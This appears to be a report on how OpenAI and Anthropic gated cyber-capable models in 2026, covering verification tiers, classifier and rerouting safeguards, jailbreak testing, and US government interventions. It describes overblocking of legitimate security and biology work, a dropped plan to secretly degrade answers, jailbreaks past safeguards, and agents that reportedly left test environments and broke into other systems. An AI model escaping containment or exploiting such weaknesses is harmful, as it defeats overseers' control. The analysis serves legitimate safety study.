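In April, OpenAI warned that it might limit its permissive models for business customers who use them through another company's cloud platform or who have zero data retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI does not keep their requests and answers. The reason was that OpenAI would know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request in these cases.

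This matters because OpenAI judges accounts over time. It can learn little from one request to examine a login page, but a series of requests that moves from one company's systems to another's may be a sign of an attack. OpenAI adds up such signals for each account, sends serious cases to human reviewers, and can warn, restrict or ban the user. It can do much less of this without stored records, or when it cannot tell a platform's users apart.

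OpenAI nevertheless offered both tiers through Amazon's cloud service from 11 August. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026), customers there still had to enrol in the programme, so OpenAI would at least know which organisations had access. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of their use it could see. By November it required separate approval for zero data retention. For GPT-6 Cyber, a later model, it generally required customers with zero data retention to set up an additional control, Private Safety Processing.

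### How far OpenAI and Anthropic differ

Like Anthropic, OpenAI wanted defenders to prepare before models with strong cyber skills spread. Anthropic started with a small invited group, while OpenAI set out to reach as many defenders as it could verify. In April, OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria that it would increasingly apply automatically.

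OpenAI added a technical argument in the system card for GPT-5.6. Its tests suggested that the model was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so OpenAI expected wide access to make people safer. This argument is reasonable for the general model but much weaker for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI trained that model to develop exploits. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

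At the highest level of access, OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes were similar, because both developers vetted the first users and blocked fewer of their requests. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak also leave room for judgement. They include the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The latter resembles Anthropic's preference for organisations that protect many others. OpenAI can also suspend a member at its sole discretion.

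Applicants may not learn which criterion they failed. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a member since April described opening a new account on the advice of OpenAI's support staff and completing Persona's check. The member then got a message that either the identity could not be verified or the account was ineligible. One complaint does not show how often this happens, but applicants will find it hard to challenge a rule they cannot see, even if the rule is objective.

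The main difference was in the lower tiers of access. OpenAI offered independent researchers and small companies a leading general model that refused fewer requests, and let the public use the same model with safeguards.

Some of that difference came from the models. GPT-5.5 was weaker at building exploits, so its wider release does not show that OpenAI would have released Mythos Preview in the same way. OpenAI also became more restrictive as its models improved. By late November, Blue no longer reduced refusals on the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Sol, so verified individuals using them faced the same safeguards as unverified users. Only organisations approved for Red could get fewer refusals on those models.

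### Who someone is and what they intend

OpenAI's programme is based on the assumption that people it can identify are less likely to do harm. This is plausible, since someone who has shown a passport is easier to trace and has more to lose than an anonymous user. But checking a passport doesn't reveal what that person plans to do, and a qualified tester could still attack a company that never hired them. In May, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to be more confident about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission. In August it still relied partly on users' legal statements.

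A thief who takes over a verified account gets its privileges without passing any check. Biometric Update distinguishes proving who owns an account from protecting that account at every later login. Physical security keys protect logins because they hold a secret that an attacker cannot easily copy, even after tricking the owner into giving up a password. OpenAI announced that it would require such keys for individuals from 1 September, and later gave existing members until 1 October.

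A security key does not stop its owner from willingly sharing access, so OpenAI also relies on contracts. OpenAI's application form for teams bars members from sharing their credentials or selling access without written consent. It makes them responsible for all activity under those credentials and requires them to report suspected misuse. A member whose breach of the terms leads to third-party claims must cover OpenAI's costs, without the usual limits on liability. These terms should worry an established company with assets and a reputation much more than a criminal with a shell company.

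OpenAI makes an exception for partners such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, which may build the models into security products and use them in work for customers. This lets organisations that would never apply for access benefit from the models. OpenAI therefore depends partly on the partners to control who uses the models and for what.

Monitoring is the best part of OpenAI's approach, because behaviour is better evidence of intent than a name. OpenAI keeps monitoring users after verifying them, and those who repeatedly seek harmful help can lose access. But OpenAI admitted in February that false alarms can make a real attacker harder to spot. It also acknowledged that a bad actor might get through its vetting, that its verification supplier might make mistakes, and that banned users might return under new identities. SecurityBrief US reported that OpenAI was also tightening its restrictions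 on high-risk organisations and countries.

OpenAI gave no figures in its April, May and August announcements for rejected applicants, closed accounts or verified users caught misusing a model, so it is hard to tell how well these controls work. The checks probably help most against casual abuse and least against an intelligence service, which can recruit people with genuine documents and set up real companies to employ them.

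A verified user with good intentions can also cause damage if the model does more than they asked. In August, OpenAI warned that reduced safeguards increased the risk from misuse and from the model's own behaviour. It urged members to let an automatic reviewer check actions that need extra permissions before the model carries them out. In November, OpenAI announced its next specialised model in *GPT‑6 Cyber* and said it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce accidents, but it offers little protection when a researcher lies about which systems they may test.

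## June 2026: one model released in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5. At first only the organisations that already had Claude Mythos Preview could use Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters but lacks Fable's blocks on security work. Anthropic said in its launch post that these organisations would find Mythos 5 about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so, at less than half the price.

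Anthropic used one model for both versions and changed the automated systems around it, whereas OpenAI had trained separate models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, to refuse less. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* pointed out that without its safeguards, Fable 5 would be as good at hacking as Mythos. By June, Anthropic thought it had the safeguards it had lacked in April. It had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

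Anthropic added the new blocks because Mythos 5 had done so well on its tests, though the company's own rules did not strictly require them. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, has two tiers of cyber risk. In the system card for the two models, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower tier, for models that help with known attack techniques but still need people to complete large operations.

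### From the classifier to the weaker model

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 to turn the missing length check in the hotel's booking program into a working exploit. A probe like those that monitored Glasswing members' use screens every request, including this one. If the probe flags the request, the conversation goes to a safeguard classifier, a second language model that Anthropic trained on examples of harmful security work. The system combines the two results to determine whether to block Fable's answer.

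If it does, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, normally answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and might also refuse to write the exploit, but it would probably help repair the length check. Anthropic considers this far better for users than a plain refusal.

The arrangement protects the public only if the substitute model is much weaker at the dangerous work, as Opus 4.8 was in June. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on sale.

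On ExploitBench, the system raised its flags after 27 turns on average, so Fable had often worked on the task for some time by then. However, Anthropic reported that the model made no progress on its cyber tests when the system blocked requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8.

The same rerouting applies to most requests about biology and chemistry, and to suspected distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic originally planned to handle a fourth area, frontier AI development, by making Fable's answers worse without telling the user. Understanding AI reported that the researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and that Anthropic dropped it the day after the launch. These requests now go openly to Opus 4.8 as well. Telling users also matters in security work, because a programmer who unknowingly gets a code review from the weaker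 model may think the code is safer than it is.

Anthropic said its early data showed rerouting in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure covers all the blocked subjects, not just cybersecurity, and it counts sessions, which may each contain many requests. It is also an average, so a professional penetration tester may be blocked nearly every day even if someone who uses Fable to write marketing copy never is. Anthropic did not say what share of the flagged sessions involved anything harmful.

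### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when very few users mean harm. The following example uses invented numbers, not measurements of Fable 5.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 95 malicious requests and 9,999 harmless ones. It would classify about 99% of all requests correctly, but fewer than one in a hundred of the requests it flagged would be malicious.

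A second check can reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. Suppose another classifier examines only the flagged requests and clears nine in ten of the harmless ones, but also mistakenly clears five of the malicious ones. The system then blocks 90 malicious requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. It lets through 9,000 more harmless requests than the first check alone would, along with five more malicious ones.

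A developer could instead make the first classifier stricter. If it caught 99 malicious requests instead of 95 but flagged 3% of the harmless ones, it would stop four more attackers and block almost 20,000 more harmless requests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attacker could do, which is hard to estimate.

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger "safety margin" than any earlier model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this margin as a band of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic enlarged the margin partly to limit the damage from jailbreaks, because an input that gets slightly past the block may reach only harmless work.

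After restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic published a list of what its classifiers should block and allow. The classifiers should block activities that mainly help attackers, such as writing malware, as well as exploit development and penetration testing, which professionals do every day. They should allow secure programming, fixing known flaws, analyzing malware and investigating attacks. An intermediate category covers work that usually helps defenders, such as scanning public systems, and Anthropic said it still blocked "a large fraction" of that work.

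The rule for finding vulnerabilities is harder to apply. Anthropic wanted to block only searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find. This makes sense in principle, because refusing to find a flaw that any attacker could find with another model protects nobody. But a classifier can hardly predict how difficult a flaw will be to find before the model has found it. The boundary also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

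### What each layer catches

Classifiers are one layer of an approach Anthropic calls defence in depth. Anthropic expects every layer to fail sometimes and relies on the others to make misuse slow and expensive.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can catch that other layers miss | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The conversation, as the model interprets it | Harmful requests on subjects that no classifier covers | A user who misleads the model may get past them |
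| Probe on internal activity | Signals inside the model as it works | Some requests whose wording looks harmless | It is only a first screen, and its flags need a second check |
| Classifier on text | The written exchange | Long tasks that look suspicious only once several pieces are in place | It cannot verify who the user is or whether they have permission |
| Account-level review | One user's activity over time | Attacks divided among many separate conversations | It needs stored records and a way to tell users apart |
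| Later detection and bans | Stored records, in the light of newer knowledge | Methods that nobody recognised at the time | The model has already helped by then |

Models trained to refuse harmful requests can be good at following a long conversation. Anthropic's reviewers tested Mythos 5 with a simulated user who asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time. The model refused the later requests because of what the earlier ones had already produced. But refusals alone are not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 has no classifier that blocks security work, and an automated attacker got it to complete most of a set of short harmful tasks.

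A probe and a text classifier work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on the method behind Anthropic's classifiers, found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it is only indirect evidence about cybersecurity, although Anthropic used the same basic design there. The combination also takes less compute, since the system runs the larger classifier only on what the probe has flagged.

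Anthropic, like OpenAI, needs stored records to connect one user's requests over time. It therefore announced that it would keep all requests to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' answers, for 30 days, even when customers use the models through another company's platform. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help Anthropic find false alarms. The time limit protects customers' privacy, but investigators who learn of an attack two months later will usually find that the records have been deleted.

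Bans come last and do the least to prevent the first harm, as the 2025 espionage campaign showed. But the developer can use stored records to find a new attack method, then train its classifiers to block it for everyone.

For cybersecurity, Mythos 5 lacks the layer that blocks requests while the model is working, just as Mythos Preview did.

### How Anthropic tested the safeguards

Anthropic built the tasks for testing Fable 5's safeguards so that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete them. If testers' attacks failed to make Fable 5 complete a task, the likely reason was therefore its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

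The testers looked for two kinds of jailbreak. A task-specific jailbreak works on a single harmful task, while a universal one works on most or all harmful tasks. Universal jailbreaks worry Anthropic more because an attacker who has one does not need to find another for each step of an attack.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | It completed 5% of short tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
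| Public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions within hours, and later some steps of longer tasks |
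| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days in all | One exploit for Firefox and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |

In a bounty, a company pays outsiders for each failure they find, which attracts many people with different ideas. But conditions in this bounty were harder for participants than for real attackers. Anthropic acknowledged that participants could not automate their attempts through its developer interface or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

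The launch post reported more than 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Testers spent most of that time attacking Opus 4.8, whose safeguards were similar, but not identical, to Fable's, and the direct tests of Fable were smaller.

The AI Security Institute's result is the most uncomfortable for Anthropic because its specialists got answers to single questions within hours, though they could not reliably complete long tasks. The institute warned against using how quickly it succeeded to compare Fable's safeguards with those of other models, since it had little time and had to adapt its methods. But its success suggests that thousands of attempts by bounty hunters cannot replace testing by a few skilled people with good tools. Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable.

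The US government forced Anthropic to suspend both models in June after researchers at Amazon got around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then trained another classifier to recognise their method. When the test was repeated, the classifier blocked the method in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

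Re-testing an attack that once succeeded can show that the fix blocks it, but not that the fix will block variations of it. To cover more variations, Anthropic had already trained the classifiers on attacks generated by its automated systems. But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging.

### The cost to defenders

Users noticed the false alarms immediately. Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, and the system handed the question to the weaker model. According to The Context (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that a request for secure code was enough to trigger the downgrade. He suspected that the system simply reacted to keywords.

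Testers at 10a Labs found that the classifiers responded to the wider pattern of an attack as well as to risky words. This is consistent with Suiche's experience, because a system can recognise patterns and still overreact to single words. Anthropic later listed secure programming as harmless work that the classifiers are not meant to block, so what happened to Suiche was a mistake by the company's own standard.

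In August, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, named the problem the "safety penalty". It defined this as the friction that arises when safeguards for the general public obstruct legitimate security work. For example, if a model refuses to take apart a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, possibly during an attack.

Talos's main example came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In July, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when its usual cloud-based model refused to help with the analysis. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, but lost time. Talos pointed out that most organisations lack the expertise to change models so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that does not refuse them.

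It also argued that open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders were accepting restrictions without getting a better tool. That may be true for reading logs or explaining malware, but it isn't for the hardest work, since the open-weight Kimi K3 achieved no complete exploit on ExploitBench. Restrictions on the best models therefore also hinder attackers who want help with that work.

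Talos recommended that organisations measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback they control. They could run an open model on their own machines, rent computing power from a provider that adds no filters, or send only the refused requests to a smaller model. Talos also suggested that companies in the same industry might share and jointly govern an unrestricted model. These precautions are sensible for a team that handles emergencies, but a shared model without refusals would be an attractive target, and the companies sharing it would face the same problem of deciding who may use it. Talos gave no figures for how often refusals delay defenders, and one case cannot show how common the problem is.

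Some of these complaints concern malware analysis or secure programming, which the system blocks by mistake, and Anthropic can fix that with a better classifier. Others concern authorised penetration tests, which Anthropic intended the classifier to block, so only a check of the user's identity and permission can help. At launch, Anthropic directed professionals with such work to Opus 4.8 and its Cyber Verification Program, which gave them fewer restrictions but not the capabilities of Mythos 5.

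Anthropic acknowledged from the start that its safeguards were stricter than ideal. It said it preferred to release the model's other abilities soon, even with excessive blocking, and would narrow the blocks later. OpenAI had made the same trade-off in February and later offered approved organisations more permissive models.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended Anthropic's choice. Mowshowitz argued that the realistic alternative to Fable was Opus 4.8 all the time, not unrestricted Mythos, so users who get Opus for 5% of their work have still gained. This is a good argument for most users, but it is much weaker for a security specialist who pays more for Fable and gets Opus for nearly all of their work, though that person can still use Opus directly.

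### Fewer false alarms in versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic began with biology, where Fable 5 had rerouted most requests. In August it cut these blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said it had accepted the earlier false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Blocked biology requests now went to Claude Opus 5, which was newer than Opus 4.8 but less capable in biology than Fable.

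Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It now let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, as it had with Opus 5, and no longer tried to separate easy flaws from difficult ones. The classifiers still blocked the riskier dual-use work. They triggered more often than Opus 5's, but Anthropic reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

Anthropic also widened the safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber skills. It reported fewer false positives in the system card, but counted only blocks it had not intended. A harmless request blocked because it falls inside the margin is therefore not counted, even though the user gets no answer. Some defenders could be blocked just as often as before, despite the reported improvement.

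Anthropic also gave Claude Enterprise customers indirect access to the stronger version by using Mythos 5.1 to power the code scanner Claude Security, which in June had run on publicly available models. Customers could use the model to find flaws but could not ask it for an exploit. This narrower access requires much less trust in the user than a general conversation with the model.

On 9 November, Anthropic released version 5.2 and lowered the price by a fifth. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invited organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos through its verification programmes. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that early tests in Anthropic's own applications produced about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with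 Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology.

Anthropic said that the safeguards were as robust as before. If so, the classifiers had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, which would help users much more than just changing the threshold for blocking requests. But the number of blocked requests alone cannot establish this, because a classifier that missed more attacks would also block fewer requests.

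Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing and exploit development, and it still sent blocked security requests to Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic had since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The gap between what the public and verified users could access had therefore grown. When Anthropic tested whether its models could find 1,829 already published vulnerabilities again, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in successive searches of Firefox, even though each round had left fewer and subtler flaws to find.

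## June to December 2026: governments enter the release decision

On 2 June 2026, the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, President Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the US government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By the end of the month, OpenAI had limited a launch at the White House's request.

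### The executive order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the U.S. National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

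The government's access lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer releases the model to those trusted partners. Many summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe the period as 30 days before public release. These release dates differ when a developer stages access. Some Glasswing members used Mythos Preview for weeks before Anthropic announced it, and under the order's text the government's access would have come before those weeks.

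Section 3(c) of the order is a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. King & Spalding also quote a post in which the White House denied that the administration was overseeing AI models and called such oversight an overreach that would harm free speech and innovation.

The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, so it is narrower than a promise not to license models. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and prevents companies from enforcing the order in court.

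The order also directed agencies to support defenders. They were to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Glasswing had mostly left out organisations of this size.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), which quoted the letter, Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026),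 a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The ban applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because American export rules define a foreign national by citizenship and residence status, not by location. A Canadian visiting Boston, for example, is a foreign national. Some of Anthropic's own employees were also foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

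Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the ban was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak and had described it only verbally. Their source was the report by Amazon's researchers. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* refers to warnings from Amazon and unnamed "other companies".

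On 12 June, Anthropic said that the technique had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. On 30 June, it added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

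If Anthropic's tests are right, the researchers had shown a way past Fable's safeguards, but not that it gave attackers anything new. Officials may have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous help, but Lutnick did not make that argument in the passages the press quoted.

According to Anthropic, the government had also helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. The government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which then issued the ban. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. It is still unclear whether Lutnick consulted the department's own testers.

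In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", the export-control term for the risk that a product reaches the wrong people or is put to the wrong use. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter, so for several days selected organisations could use Mythos 5, the version without cyber blocks, but nobody could use Fable 5, the version with them. This makes sense if the department trusted the selected organisations more than it trusted the safeguards.

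Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that all the selected organisations were American. Cyber defenders in allied countries therefore still had no access. On 1 June, the European Commission had confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos, according to PPC Land. Eleven days later, the US government showed that it could override such an agreement for Anthropic's newest models.

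Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

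As of 30 June, Mythos 5 was available again, but only to the approved American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer it to anyone, but the company was still coordinating with the government on when other Glasswing members could have access.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of computer chips to China, according to Just Security. Applying one to the use of a model over the internet was new, and the legal basis for doing so is doubtful.

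Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, but restricted all foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries.

For foreigners inside the United States, the case depends on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its parameters or code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Structured access depends on the same distinction between using a model and receiving it.

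The government's best reply is that distillation might let a foreign laboratory gradually obtain the technology itself. The essay compares this to compiled software, which the rules exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can, with much effort, reconstruct source code from it. This is a strong answer for foreigners in the United States, but it does not settle whether serving users abroad is an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the controls.

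### GPT-5.6 and its twenty customers

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the arrangement more mildly, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". But Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told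 employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

OpenAI's test results gave plausible grounds for caution. The company reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench with about a third as many output tokens. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not assemble a complete one. Anthropic had decided in April to release Mythos Preview, which had similar scores, only to organisations it had chosen.

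OpenAI complied but objected to the process becoming the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users including defenders and foreign partners. The company called the limited preview the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. It released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

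### Whether this is licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that had published his full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the steps combined to create such a system, though no single step did. In his account, the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, OpenAI took note and accepted the limits, and officials then gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

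Some on the right agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 had confirmed its author's earlier view that the June order was the start of involuntary preapproval.

Officially, the framework is voluntary and creates no licence, which seems legally correct. Just Security argued that the administration could not have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that courts would immediately stop any attempt. In practice, the courts did not act that quickly. Anthropic shut off its models within hours, and Lutnick ended the controls after two weeks of talks with the company.

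Conner's description fits June and early July well. The letter to Anthropic literally imposed a licence requirement, though only for foreign users and only after the launch. The GPT-5.6 preview was closer to licensing before release, because officials decided who could be a customer. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company contrasted its voluntary cooperation with Anthropic's situation. But OpenAI had a strong reason to agree, because it had just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight.

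Much less evidence is available since August. The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the framework, but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, but the framework is not. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that week agreed to the arrangement. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell what a developer has promised or what happens if it refuses.

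According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining "state of the art". This limited scope does not fit a general licensing system. The framework leaves out open models, which nobody can recall after release. Open models were less capable than closed ones in August, so the exclusion may do little harm at first, but it will matter more if they catch up.

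The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the list of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), states that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release their products. This claim goes further than the public record, which shows such control over two developers in June and July. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

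The secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. Conner pointed out that the administration had been in a separate legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner also accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Under an ordinary licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and how to appeal.

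### What government testers can require

Government testers measure what a model can do and try to defeat its safeguards. In the United States, CAISI does much of this work. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test unreleased models for national security risks, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). Anthropic had already worked with government testers for nearly two years.

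After the export controls, Anthropic promised these testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, computing power, and help from its staff. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and to send it new safeguards for independent testing. These promises are not entirely voluntary, because Lutnick can bring back the controls if Anthropic fails to cooperate.

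The executive order added the NSA's classified benchmarks. Officials share the results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The order gives testers no power to demand a model or delay its release.

Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on developers' cooperation since the government set it up in 2023, and its findings do not bind them. Its specialists got past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic launched the model anyway. The institute's influence comes from the quality of its tests and from publishing results that can embarrass a company.

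### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission has formal powers that the testers lack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August report in The Next Web.

The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

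The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Commission has no authority over such tests because the Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can argue that they never meant to test in the real world, and the Commission can answer that the agents reached real systems anyway. If the companies are right, the Commission would have more power over a model after its launch than during the tests used to decide whether it is safe to launch.

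### Who could stop a release under a new law

Anthropic objected to Lutnick's letter on 12 June, but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

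In an article for the Center for American Progress, Conner named the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts in Congress to address these issues. Conner wanted a law letting the executive branch temporarily restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the decision.

| Basis for action | Who could stop a release | What they would have to show |
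|---|---|---|
| The June executive order | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Export controls, as Lutnick used them in June | The commerce secretary, for foreign users | Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A court, at the government's request | An imminent catastrophic risk |
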